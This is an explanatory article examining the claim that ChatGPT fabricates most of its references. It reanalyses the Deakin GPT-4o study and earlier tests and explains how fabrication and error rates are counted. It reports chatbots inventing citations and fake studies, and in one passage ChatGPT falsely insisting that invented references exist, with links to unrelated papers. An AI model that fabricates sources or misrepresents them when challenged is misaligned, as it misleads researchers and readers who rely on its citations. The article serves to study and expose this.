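# The claim that ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time

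## What counts as a fabricated reference

The claim comes from the headline of Gus Mallett's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, which the technology site Tech.co published on 20 November 2025. The article covers research at Deakin University in Australia, in which ChatGPT invented about a fifth of the references it supplied. More than half of all the references had some fault, but most of the faulty ones pointed to real publications and had a detail wrong, such as a year or page number.

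Mallett writes in his opening sentence that ChatGPT "fabricates or erroneously cites" references in more than half of cases. This is closer to the findings than his headline, which leaves out "or erroneously cites" and so presents the figure for all faulty references as the figure for fabricated ones.

Many people now ask chatbots for references. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) mention a survey in which nearly 70% of mental health scientists reported using ChatGPT for research tasks such as drafting and coding. Readers follow a reference to see what a statement is based on, which they can't do if the reference is invented.

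### The parts of a reference

A reference is the full entry for a source, usually at the end of a paper. Here is one in a common style:

> Harlow, J., & Petrov, M. (2018). Sleep and appetite in hospital nurses on night shifts. *Journal of Occupational Rest*, 12(3), 145–158. doi:10.1234/jor.2018.145

Neither the article nor the journal exists, but suppose both do. The entry gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume (12), issue (3) and pages. With these details, a librarian could find the article on a shelf.

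The last item, the DOI (digital object identifier), does the same job online. It has a prefix, which begins with "10." and belongs to whoever registers the publication, and a suffix, which the registrant chooses. DataCite's *DOI Basics* explains that anyone can use the DOI system's own server to turn a DOI into a link to the publication. Each DOI identifies only one thing and stays the same if the journal changes owners.

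The example DOI appears to encode the journal, the year and the first page. Some registrants do build their suffixes that way, but the International DOI Foundation's *Numbering* warns that nobody can safely infer anything from the string. Only the DOI's record shows what it identifies. A DOI can therefore look right for an article but belong to a different one, or not be registered at all.

Articles in medicine and the life sciences often also have a PMID, which is their record number in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free database. The NLM describes it as a number of one to eight digits, and according to CSULB's *What is PMID?*, a university library's help page, PMIDs never change and are never reused. PubMed holds more than 40 million records, with numbers starting at 1, so a PMID picked at random from that range will probably open a real record for an unrelated paper.

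### From an accurate reference to an invented one

The reference to Harlow and Petrov is accurate because every detail matches the article. If the year were changed to 2019 and the first page to 154, those two details would no longer match.

> Harlow, J., & Petrov, M. (2019). Sleep and appetite in hospital nurses on night shifts. *Journal of Occupational Rest*, 12(3), 154–158. doi:10.1234/jor.2018.145

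A reference with errors still leads to a real article, which a reader can find by searching for the title. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as genuine if they could find a real publication that closely matched both its title and its authors. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, used nearly the same rule. They treated even a wrong journal name as an error in a real reference, not as a sign of fabrication. Neither team counted formatting mistakes, such as missing italics or a stray capital, as errors.

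Next, keep the journal, the volume and the pages of the original but change one author and the title.

> Harlow, J., & Lindqvist, A. (2018). Night work and eating patterns among ward staff. *Journal of Occupational Rest*, 12(3), 145–158. doi:10.1234/jor.2018.145

Neither Harlow and Lindqvist nor anyone else wrote such an article, so the reference is fabricated, although much of it is true. The journal exists, Harlow publishes in it, and the DOI works, though it opens the article on sleep and appetite. Such mixtures are normal. In Walters and Wilder's test, only 2% of the journal articles that ChatGPT invented named an invented journal.

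A reference counts as fabricated if a search doesn't find it, so the label's accuracy depends on how good the search was. Both teams searched Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and other databases. If they still couldn't find a reference, they looked through the journal issue itself and searched the publisher's website.

Some cases are still borderline. Linardon and colleagues describe an earlier test of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in which all five references on one topic had the title of a real paper but the wrong authors. A checker who requires both the title and authors to match could call all five fabricated, while one who only checks whether the reader can find the paper would call them references with errors.

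The last kind of fault is an unsupported citation, in which the source is real and correctly described but does not back the statement. The accurate entry would become one if it were cited for the sentence "Night shifts double a nurse's risk of diabetes," because Harlow and Petrov studied sleep and appetite and reported nothing about diabetes. The DOI opens the right article and every number is correct, so the only way to notice the fault is to read the article.

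Most tests of ChatGPT's references don't check whether the cited work supports the claim. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a 2026 paper on references about orthopaedic surgery, reports that 49% were fully correct when compared with their PubMed records. It did not check whether the studies supported the medical claims, so it presents the 49% as an upper bound.

### Writing from memory and searching the web

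ChatGPT produces text with a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. The model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Without a search, it writes references the same way.

Suppose a user asks for sources on the sleep of nurses, and the model has written "Harlow, J., &" so far. If the training text contained the article by Harlow and Petrov hundreds of times in the same form, "Petrov" is by far the most likely continuation, and the rest of the reference will probably be right too. If the article appeared only two or three times, other surnames that are common in papers on sleep are also plausible continuations. If the model picks "Lindqvist", it then completes a reference by Harlow and Lindqvist with a likely year, title and journal.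 It doesn't look anything up at any point. Each pick is also partly random, so the same request can produce different references on another day.

The format of a reference is much easier to predict than its content, because millions of references share a few patterns. All 636 references in Walters and Wilder's test followed American Psychological Association style, and the invented ones had the same small formatting errors as the real ones, so neat formatting is not evidence that a source exists.

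Numbers are harder to get right than titles. Among the real works that the better of their two models cited, 3% had a wrong title, while 13% of the articles and chapters had a wrong volume, issue or page number. This fits the account above, since the words of a title are related in meaning, but a topic like nurses and sleep doesn't make page 145 more likely than page 154. A model could also decline to give a reference when it has none it can rely on, which researchers call abstention. It often writes one anyway, which has to do with how developers train and test it.

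With web search, ChatGPT can copy a reference's authors and title from a page it has retrieved instead of predicting them from its training. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries and sends them to a search provider. After reviewing the first results, it may send narrower queries. The answer can include links that the user can open.

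ChatGPT can still copy details incorrectly or choose the wrong page. OpenAI tells users that citations from a search may be incorrect, and advises them to open a source and check that it supports the answer. Even when a link leads to a real page, that page may not support the answer.

Users cannot always tell in advance whether ChatGPT will search the web. It may search on its own when a question seems to need current information, or the user can select the search tool. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that without a search, the answer is based on what the model learned in training. Users can tell that ChatGPT searched if the reply cites web sources.

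### ChatGPT and the models inside it

The model behind ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5 and added GPT-4 for paying users in March 2023. GPT-4o came in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by versions such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. In October 2026 GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 in ordinary chats, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). Paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, and free users got GPT-6 Luna.

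Two people can put the same question to ChatGPT on the same day and get answers from different models, which can differ greatly in how often they invent references. In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder gave the same 42 essay questions to GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT, and GPT-4, the paid version. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, so the claim that ChatGPT invents more than half its references was true only of the free version that week.

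The Deakin researchers tested GPT-4o in June 2025. By the time the headline appeared in November, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. A figure for "ChatGPT" needs a model, a date, and a note of whether web search was on.

### One hundred references, several percentages

Suppose a model supplies 100 references and a librarian checks them all. She finds that 20 match no publication, 36 are real but have at least one wrong detail, and 44 are accurate. (These numbers are close to the Deakin result.) Several percentages describe that one list correctly:

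| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate: invented references among all references | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Total fault rate: invented or with errors, among all references | 56 of 100 | 56% |
| References with errors among the real ones | 36 of 80 | 45% |
| Invented references among the faulty ones | 20 of 56 | 36% |

The 45% is a share of only the 80% of references that are real, because an invented reference has no true details to compare it with. It can't be added to the 20% to get 65%, since the two percentages have different denominators.

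Something like this seems to have happened with the Deakin study. PsyPost's *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors* gives a higher figure than Mallett's headline for the same data. The phrase "nearly two-thirds" is also in the paper's abstract, but the counts in the paper give 56%. The two-thirds probably came from adding 19.9% of all the references to 45.4% of the real ones, which makes 65.3%.

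The definition of a fault matters as much as the denominator, because it can change the rates even when the model's list stays the same. Suppose five of the librarian's 20 invented references have a real title and the wrong authors. If she counts them as errors instead of fabrications, the fabrication rate drops from 20% to 15%, and the total fault rate stays at 56%. Suppose also that a wrong DOI is the only fault in 12 of the references with errors. If she ignores DOIs, the total fault rate falls to 44%.

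Studies differ in whether they count a wrong DOI or link as an error. Linardon and colleagues checked DOIs and found more errors there than in any other detail. Walters and Wilder checked links separately and left them out of their error count. Walters and Wilder found errors in 24% of GPT-4's real references, and Linardon and colleagues found them in 45% of GPT-4o's. Because the studies counted errors differently, these figures do not show that the newer model was worse.

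The word "hallucination" also makes comparison harder. Walters and Wilder use it for any factually incorrect response, and OpenAI's examples include wrong dates and overconfident answers as well as invented sources. The "hallucination rate" for the librarian's list could be 20% or 56%, depending on who reports it.

A model that gives fewer references than requested also complicates the calculation. If a user asks for 100 references and the model gives only 60, of which 12 are invented, its fabrication rate is again 20%, because the rate covers only the references it gave. The user has eight fewer invented references to weed out than in the first list, and perhaps fewer good ones too.

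## The study behind the headline

Jake Linardon and five colleagues at Deakin University's School of Psychology wanted to know whether ChatGPT's references get worse as the topic gets more obscure. Earlier tests had compared whole disciplines, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why a model does better in one than another. Linardon and colleagues instead compared ChatGPT's references on three mental health disorders. The overall share of faulty references, which made the news, was only one result of that comparison.

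Linardon and colleagues collected their data in June 2025 and submitted the paper to *JMIR Mental Health*, an open-access journal, on 9 July. They received the reviewers' comments on 22 August and sent back a revised version two days later. The journal published it on 12 November. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the review, but the published text still describes GPT-4o as the most recent version of GPT.

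### Six literature reviews

The three disorders were major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder (repeatedly eating large amounts with a feeling of lost control) and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others hardly notice). Depression is the best known and most studied of the three, and body dysmorphic disorder is the least.

For each disorder, the team had GPT-4o write two literature reviews. The general one was to cover the disorder itself, its effects on society and its treatment. The specialised one was to cover the evidence for digital interventions (treatment delivered through apps, websites and the like). The three disorders differ even more in how much these interventions have been studied, with over 100 trials for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder.

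Linardon and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as an academic researcher and write reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations to peer-reviewed sources, preferably from the last ten years. They modelled the wording on earlier tests such as Walters and Wilder's and changed only the name of the disorder between reviews. They opened a new session and cleared the chat history each time so that no answer could influence a later one. They also avoided testing the prompts on GPT-4o beforehand.

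The team wanted to imitate what a typical researcher would type, so they deliberately left out more elaborate prompting methods, such as giving the model worked examples or retrieved documents. Their results therefore apply to plain requests, and a more careful prompt might do better.

GPT-4o followed the instructions loosely. None of the six reviews came near 2,000 words; they ranged from 1,096 to 1,326. Five had more than 20 references, and the specialised review on body dysmorphic disorder had 17. Of the 176 references in total, 165 were to journal articles and the rest to books and book chapters.

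### Sorting the references

The team first looked for each reference in Google Scholar. If nothing matched, they searched for the full list of authors, in case those people had written something similar, and then for the full title. If that failed, they repeated the process in Google, Scopus (a large commercial database of research papers), PubMed and WorldCat (a joint catalogue of thousands of libraries). Finally, they went through the journal volume and issue listed in the reference and searched the publisher's website. They called a reference fabricated only when none of these searches found it.

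Each extra step could only change a reference from "fabricated" to "real", so the team is unlikely to have labeled many real publications as fabricated. They might still have missed an obscure book chapter, but nearly all the references were to journal articles, which are easier to trace.

The checkers decided how closely a publication had to match a reference's title and authors. They accepted 22 references with a mistake in the title and 21 with a mistake in the author list. The paper doesn't report whether two people sorted the references independently or how often they agreed.

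A stricter checker might have called some of these fabricated. If she rejected all of them, and no reference had both mistakes, she would count 43 more fabrications. The total would then be 78 out of 176, or 44%, and the headline's claim would still be false.

The team checked each real reference's authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue, pages and DOI against the actual publication. A reference was counted as having errors if any of these details was wrong, but not if one was merely missing. An appendix lists GPT-4o's references beside the correct ones, so readers can redo the sorting themselves.

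### What the counts show

Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45.4%) had errors and 77 were accurate. The "more than half" figure comes from adding the fabricated references to the real ones with errors, which gives 99 of 176, or 56%.

The counts vary widely from review to review. The last column gives the share of each review's references that were either fabricated or contained errors.

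| Review | References | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Accurate | Total fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 35 | 1 (3%) | 8 | 26 | 26% |
| Depression, digital | 33 | 3 (9%) | 15 | 15 | 55% |
| Binge eating, general | 36 | 6 (17%) | 12 | 18 | 50% |
| Binge eating, digital | 24 | 11 (46%) | 5 | 8 | 67% |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 31 | 10 (32%) | 18 | 3 | 90% |
| Body dysmorphic, digital | 17 | 4 (24%) | 6 | 7 | 59% |
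| All six | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 | 77 | 56% |

GPT-4o didn't invent more than half of the references in any of the six reviews. It came closest in the review on digital interventions for binge eating disorder, where it invented 11 of 24. In the general review on depression, it invented 1 of 35.

The general review on body dysmorphic disorder was an outlier, with only three accurate references out of 31. Of the other 145 references, 71 (49%) were faulty, so without that review the study would not have supported the claim of "more than half."

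GPT-4o got DOIs wrong more often than any other detail. When a real reference came with a DOI, the DOI was incorrect 38% of the time. Volumes, issues and page numbers were each wrong in just under 30% of cases, years in 23%, and titles, journal names and author lists in about 15% each.

These mistakes tended to occur together. There were 261 errors across the eight details, spread over only 64 references, or about four in each. One reason may be that the details depend on each other. Most journals start a new volume every year, so a model that gets the year wrong will probably get the volume wrong too.

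GPT-4o also supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 fabricated references. Twelve of the DOIs didn't work, and the other 21 were valid but belonged to articles on unrelated subjects. Someone who clicks on one of those 21 lands on a real journal page, and will notice the problem only by comparing the article's title with the one in the reference.

### The effect of a less familiar topic

The study's main result was that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. If the true rate were the same for all three disorders, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in a thousand (chi-square test, P = .001).

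Linardon and colleagues had expected this because the model learns from existing text, and there is much less text about the two rarer topics. Their explanation is consistent with how a model writes a reference when it doesn't search, which is by predicting the words.

Body dysmorphic disorder is less studied than binge eating disorder, yet the two have almost the same fabrication rate. Among the real references, however, 60% were accurate for binge eating disorder, close to the 64% for depression, but only 29% were for body dysmorphic disorder. The combined share of fabricated and inaccurate references does rise as the disorders become less studied, from 40% for depression to 57% for binge eating disorder and 79% for body dysmorphic disorder.

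The evidence that GPT-4o does worse on specialised topics is weaker. It invented 24% of the references in the three specialised reviews and 17% in the three general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .21). Among the individual disorders, the difference was clearest for binge eating disorder, where the rate rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one. For depression, the number of fabrications hardly changed, but the share of real references that were accurate fell from 77% to 50%.

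For body dysmorphic disorder, by contrast, the specialised review had a somewhat lower fabrication rate than the general one, and 54% of its real references were accurate, against 14% in the general review. The team called this unexpected and didn't explain it. Perhaps the model did better because the literature on digital treatment of this disorder is tiny, so anyone who writes about it cites the same few trials, and the model has seen those trials often. GPT-4o stopped at 17 references, which would fit this explanation, but the study can't confirm it.

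The team ran more than a dozen such comparisons and reported no adjustment for their number, so one or two could be statistically significant by luck. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is strong enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. The differences between general and specialised reviews are less secure, since most have P values of .01 to .03.

The earlier test of Google's Bard, which Linardon and colleagues cite, does not support the idea that narrow topics are riskier. McGowan and colleagues (2023) asked Bard about a broad topic, hallucinations in schizophrenia. None of its ten references was accurate, and several linked to unrelated papers. On a narrower topic, the use of language-processing software to assess suicidal behaviour, its five references at least led to real papers with matching titles. But 15 references from a different chatbot are too few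 to establish whether narrow topics are riskier.

### How 56% became "nearly two-thirds"

The Deakin team counted 99 fabricated or inaccurate citations out of 176, or 56%, but they wrote in the paper's abstract that the share was nearly two-thirds.

Adding the 19.9% to the 45.4%, despite their different denominators, gives 65.3%. An error in the paper's discussion leads to almost the same number. Linardon and colleagues write there that 77 of the 141 real citations contained errors, but their own table shows that 77 were accurate and 64 had errors. Adding the mistaken 77 to the 35 fabricated citations gives 112 out of 176, or 64%. Linardon and colleagues don't show their calculation, so it is impossible to tell which mistake was responsible, if either was.

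The phrase "nearly two-thirds" was a late addition. The abstract that the team submitted in July, titled *Citation Fabrication by Large Language Models in Mental Health Research*, has the same counts but not the phrase, and concludes only that the rates of fabrication and error varied with the topic and the prompt.

Another mistake entered the abstract after submission. The published abstract lists 20 of the 34 real references on body dysmorphic disorder, or 59%, as accurate. The table lists three accurate references in the general review and seven in the specialised one, for a total of ten, or 29%, the same total as in the results section. The wrong number makes the three disorders look nearly alike, at 64%, 60% and 59%, which doesn't fit the P value of .003 printed beside them. People who read only the abstract would miss one of the largest differences the study found.

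The press release repeated "nearly two-thirds", as did the headline and text of PsyPost's article. Karina Petrova, who wrote the article, must have looked beyond the abstract, because she gives the correct 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. She also correctly reports 35 fabrications out of 176. A one-line calculation would have exposed the error, but it requires the number 99, which appears nowhere in the paper.

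The journal does not seem to have corrected any of the three slips. In July 2026 the Linardon article's page carried no correction notice, and all three were still in the text. Deakin University's record of the article, last revised in December 2025, contains the two slips from the abstract. By late November 2026 the journal's list of works citing the article had grown to about 40, none of which is a correction.

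None of these slips affects the counts. The counts for the six reviews in the table add up to the row totals, which give 56%.

### How "incorrect" became "fabricates"

Tech.co's article appeared on 20 November 2025, the same day as PsyPost's, and was more accurate on this point. Mallett did his own calculation instead of relying on the abstract's conclusion. He found that 77 of the 176 references (43.8%) were accurate and that the other 56.2% were "either made up or contained errors". He also reported that 19.9% of the references were completely fabricated.

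An early copy of Mallett's article has a subheading that would have made a correct headline: "ChatGPT Citations Incorrect More Than Half the Time, Says Study". "Incorrect" covers both invented references and real ones with errors such as a wrong page number. The headline uses "Fabricates" instead, which implies that 99 references were invented when only 35 were.

The same copy opens with a box of key takeaways, which contains a different mistake. According to the box, ChatGPT fabricated 35 references and "made errors on 141 (45.4%)". But 141 is the number of real references, and 64 of them (45.4%) had errors. If 35 references had been fabricated and another 141 had errors, none of the 176 would have been correct, yet the next sentence in the box gives the number of correct references as 77. The article's main text is correct, but someone who read only the headline and the box would have come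 away with two false claims.

The difference matters because a statement that relies only on one of the 35 fabricated references has no support. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), a separate test that included GPT-5.3, makes the same distinction for doctors: a misspelled author name doesn't change how much weight a study deserves, but a clinical trial that never took place deserves none. In that test too, most of the faulty GPT references were not fabricated.

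The paper contains one figure that would justify the headline. In their introduction, Linardon and colleagues cite Walters and Wilder's finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated. That result was more than two years old by then and concerned a different model from the one Linardon and colleagues tested.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

A sample of 176 references gives only an estimate of how often GPT-4o invented references on these topics. If each reference were an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval around the 19.9% fabrication rate would run from about 15% to 26%. (Over many repetitions of a study, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.) For the total fault rate of 56%, the interval would be 49% to 63%, so even under this generous assumption the true rate could be slightly below half.

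But the references were not independent. They came in six batches, and the references in each batch share a topic and a text. The model also generates each reference based partly on the earlier ones, so whatever causes one error may well cause more. A single bad review could therefore add ten bad references at once, which makes the effective sample size much smaller than 176.

The share of fabricated references ranged from 3% to 46% across the six reviews, a much wider spread than chance would produce if the references were independent draws. A rough calculation that treats the six reviews as the units, instead of the 176 references, gives an interval of about 4% to 36%. This interval shouldn't be taken too literally either, since six units are very few for the method and the team deliberately chose different topics. So "about a fifth" is a fair description of these six texts but a loose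 guess about anything else.

The team analysed only one output per prompt, which they list as a limitation because GPT-4o's answers vary from one run to the next. Running each prompt several times could have reduced the uncertainty. The 46% rate for digital treatment of binge eating disorder, for example, is based on 24 references in one text. Even if these were independent, the confidence interval would run from 28% to 65%. A second run could have brought the rate down to that of the other reviews or raised it above half.

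The single runs also weaken the finding on familiarity. There are only two texts for each disorder, and the chi-square test treats their references as independent, so the true probability of a chance result is higher than one in a thousand. Both reviews on depression had lower fabrication rates than any of the other four, as expected if familiarity matters, but with six texts this would happen by chance about one time in fifteen.

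Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested what happens when runs are repeated. She gave four AI tools a standard prompt, collected up to 20 records at a time, and compared the results with a list that librarians would produce. The set of publications returned varied across sixteen runs. More formal search queries raised the share of records she could verify but didn't make the sets repeatable. Her study concerns literature searches, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-4o's invented references would vary, but it gives little reason to trust a single run.

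More fundamentally, the Deakin paper doesn't say whether web search was on, although ChatGPT could already search the web in June 2025. The paper attributes its results to what the model had learned in training and mentions that the prompts didn't include retrieved documents, which suggests that GPT-4o was answering from memory. The twelve dead DOIs also suggest this, since a model that copies a DOI from a publisher's page should rarely produce one that doesn't exist. But this is only an inference, and if search was on, a 20% fabrication rate would be a far worse result for ChatGPT than if it was off.

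The study also counts a wrong DOI as an error. This is defensible, because a DOI exists to lead the reader to the right article, but a reference whose only fault is its DOI is still easy to use, and some other studies would have counted it as correct. The table doesn't show how many such references there were, but it does show that at least 44 references had an error other than the DOI. That total comes from adding up the count of the most frequent non-DOI error in each of the six reviews, which, in the order used above, are 5, 10, 9, 3, 12 and 5.

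At most 20 of the 64 references with errors had nothing wrong except the DOI. Leaving out all 20 would reduce the number of faulty references from 99 to 79, or 45% of all references. The fault rate without DOI errors is therefore between 45% and 56%, which may or may not be more than half. The fabrication rate is 19.9% either way, because the team didn't use DOIs to decide whether a publication was real.

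The 77 accurate references describe a publication correctly, but the team didn't check whether those publications support the sentences GPT-4o attached them to. Linardon and a partly different group of colleagues addressed that question in a follow-up paper, *Fluency Without Fidelity* (2026), which covers errors in the claims that language models attribute to their citations.

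## Early tests in which more than half were invented

In the spring of 2023, Mallett's headline would have been close to the truth. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and several teams that checked its references found that most did not exist. Other teams found that well under half were invented. The teams had asked for different kinds of references and differed on how wrong a reference must be to count as invented.

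### Forty-two student essays

William Walters, a librarian, and Esther Wilder, a sociologist, asked ChatGPT for the kind of short literature review that American universities expect of first-year students. They chose 42 broad topics, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt much like the one the Deakin team later used, but asked for at least five sources instead of 20. Both models stopped early, so Walters and Wilder typed "Please continue" and ignored anything after the first bibliography.

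The 84 essays contained 636 references. GPT-3.5 supplied 222, about five per essay, and invented 121 of them (55%). GPT-4, the paid version, supplied 414, about ten per essay, and invented 74 (18%). GPT-4 produced more than three times as many real references, 340 compared with 101.

The fabrication rate also depended on what kind of publication the model was citing:

| Type of publication | Fabricated by GPT-3.5 | Fabricated by GPT-4 |
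|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |

Books made up about a third of GPT-3.5's references and lowered its overall fabrication rate to 55%. Someone who wanted only journal articles from it would probably have gotten a higher share of invented references. GPT-4 was much better at articles and books but no better at chapters, although 33 chapters are too few to say much about either model. Chapters may be harder because the reference has to name both the chapter and the book. More than half of the chapters that GPT-3.5 invented were in books that don't exist either.

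Only one of the 84 essays, written by GPT-3.5, came with a warning: "These are sample bibliography entries and are not meant to represent actual sources". Five of the essays were reports of studies that nobody had carried out, with invented methods and results, instead of literature reviews.

### From 55% to 74%

Walters and Wilder used every search method and database that earlier tests of ChatGPT had used, and also looked for books on Amazon. When they found a cited work, they compared the reference with it. A substantive error was a wrong author, title, year, journal, publisher, volume, issue or page number, or an omission that would make the text hard to find. They counted a missing publisher as only a formatting error.

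By this standard, 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one error. The year was wrong in 22% of GPT-3.5's real references and 16% of GPT-4's. For older works, the models often gave the year the text went online instead of the year it was published.

Walters and Wilder don't give the total share of references that were either fabricated or real but contained errors, but it can be calculated from their figures. Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 121 were fabricated and about 43 were real but contained errors, for a total of about 164, or 74%. Of GPT-4's 414 references, 74 were fabricated and about 82 were real but contained errors, for a total of about 156, or 38%.

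That 38% can't be compared directly with the 56% that Linardon and colleagues found for GPT-4o, because they counted wrong DOIs as errors, while Walters and Wilder did not count wrong links. Only about 27 of GPT-4's 340 real references had a link, so few links could have been wrong. Books also affect the comparison, because they have no volume or issue number to get wrong. They made up 30% of GPT-4's references, while nearly all of GPT-4o's were to journal articles.

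The fabrication rates are easier to compare because both teams used nearly the same rule for counting a reference as fabricated. The rates were 18% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-4o, but the Deakin sample was too small and clustered for the two-point gap to be meaningful.

### Medical tests on either side of half

For *Learning to Fake It* (2023), Gravel, D’Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu put 20 medical questions to GPT-3.5 in February 2023 and followed up each answer with "Do you have references for this?" They planned to rate how relevant the references were, but when they couldn't find any of the first six articles, they changed the plan to check whether the references existed.

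They checked up to three references per answer, 59 in total, and could not find 41 of them (69%). Eight of the 18 real ones had errors, so 83% of the references were either missing or flawed. Fifteen references were to websites, and ten of those were missing. Web pages move and disappear, so a few of the ten may once have existed. But this doesn't explain the result, because 31 of the 42 references to journal articles (74%) were also missing, almost the same as Walters and Wilder's 73% for articles from the same model.

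When Gravel and colleagues told ChatGPT that they couldn't find two of the references, it replied that both were in PubMed and supplied links. The links led to unrelated papers.

Two months later, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) reported a fabrication rate of 47% in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*. They had GPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for a general audience, each with at least three references to articles in Medline, the main part of PubMed, and a PubMed ID for every reference. Two researchers independently searched for each reference. Of the 115 references, 54 were fabricated, 53 were real but had errors, and 8 were accurate.

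The total fault rate in that test was 93%, but wrong PMIDs contributed a lot to it. GPT-3.5 got the PMID wrong in 93% of cases and the volume or the page numbers, the next most frequent errors, in 64%. If the test had not required PMIDs, the total could have been as low as 64%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this requirement may have made the references look worse.

The results also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 invented 66% of its references in papers on healthcare disparities, but only about 35% in papers on prevention or recent advances. Across medical fields, the rate ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, though each field had only about a dozen references.

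Other medical tests from 2023 also found fabrication rates both above and below half. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* tested ChatGPT on drugs to prevent migraine and found that 66% of 115 references were not real. ChatGPT produced convincing studies even for drugs that have no role in treating migraine. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* checked 610 references on kidney disease and found that 31% were fabricated.

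The lowest figure comes from Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*. They asked ChatGPT to think up 50 research topics for medical students in India and write a research proposal on each. They could not find 28 (16%) of the 178 references in the proposals. Another 41 were to real articles but had a DOI that didn't work or led somewhere else.

Walters and Wilder pooled six earlier tests, including those by Gravel, Bhattacharyya, Athaluri and their colleagues, and found that 51% of 732 references were fabricated. This is probably the best single figure for early ChatGPT, but nearly half of the references came from one test on radiology, where the rate was 64%. The highest rate in the pool, 94%, comes from just 18 references about geography.

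### Looking for trials on the shoulder

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that meets fixed criteria. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, used 11 such reviews on injuries of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint. In July 2023 they gave the reviews' criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard and asked for matching trials. They called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

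By that rule, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 55 of 139 references (39.6%), GPT-4 34 of 119 (28.6%) and Bard 95 of 104 (91.4%). Only Bard, which is not ChatGPT, was above half. Bard often repeated itself with small changes, and in one list four of the five invented titles began with the same nine words.

Chelli and colleagues tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version returned more papers. This may have raised the fabrication rates, since a model that has to list more papers will eventually run out of ones that appeared often in its training data.

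Most of the real references were of little use for the task. Only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references were among the trials the human reviewers had included. Chelli and colleagues had asked for randomised trials, but fewer than half of the real papers that either ChatGPT model gave were randomised.

In their data, the share of faulty references also depends heavily on whether a wrong DOI counts as a fault. Of GPT-4's 119 references, 34 were hallucinated and 85 were real under the two-of-three rule. At most 16 of the real ones had a mistake in the authors, title, journal, date or issue, so without counting DOIs, no more than 50 references (42%) were faulty. But 67 of the real ones had a wrong DOI, and counting those raises the total to at least 101 (85%).

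### One reference under five rules

The invented example of Harlow and Petrov's article on nurses shows how the rules differ. Suppose that ChatGPT gets everything right except the authors:

> Moreau, C., & Lindqvist, A. (2018). Sleep and appetite in hospital nurses on night shifts. *Journal of Occupational Rest*, 12(3), 145–158. doi:10.1234/jor.2018.145

| Test | When a reference counts as real | Verdict |
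|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Title and authors both match a real work, at least nearly | Fabricated |
| Chelli and colleagues | No more than one of title, first author and year is wrong | Real |
| Gravel and colleagues | In practice, the title belongs to a real article | Real, with a major error |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | The researchers can confirm that the work exists | Probably real, with errors |
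| Athaluri and colleagues | Any part of the article turns up in a search | Real |

If ChatGPT also gives the wrong year, 2016, two of the three details are wrong, and Chelli and colleagues call the reference hallucinated. The other verdicts stay the same.

If the reference instead restored Harlow and Petrov as authors, kept 2016, and changed the title to "Sleep and appetite of hospital nurses working night shifts", Walters and Wilder would presumably accept it as a near-match and record a real reference with errors. Chelli and colleagues would still call it hallucinated if they treat the reworded title as wrong. So neither rule is stricter in every case, and there is no simple way to convert one team's rate into the other's.

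The rules don't explain the whole spread. Gravel and colleagues found that 69% of references were invented and Athaluri and colleagues found 16%, though both accepted a reference if its title led to a real article. Much of the difference probably came from the questions. Gravel and colleagues took theirs from studies published at the end of 2022, more than a year after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the model could not have seen the most relevant papers. Athaluri and colleagues let ChatGPT choose its own topics, and it chose subjects with many papers to cite, such as the effect of exercise on cognitive function.

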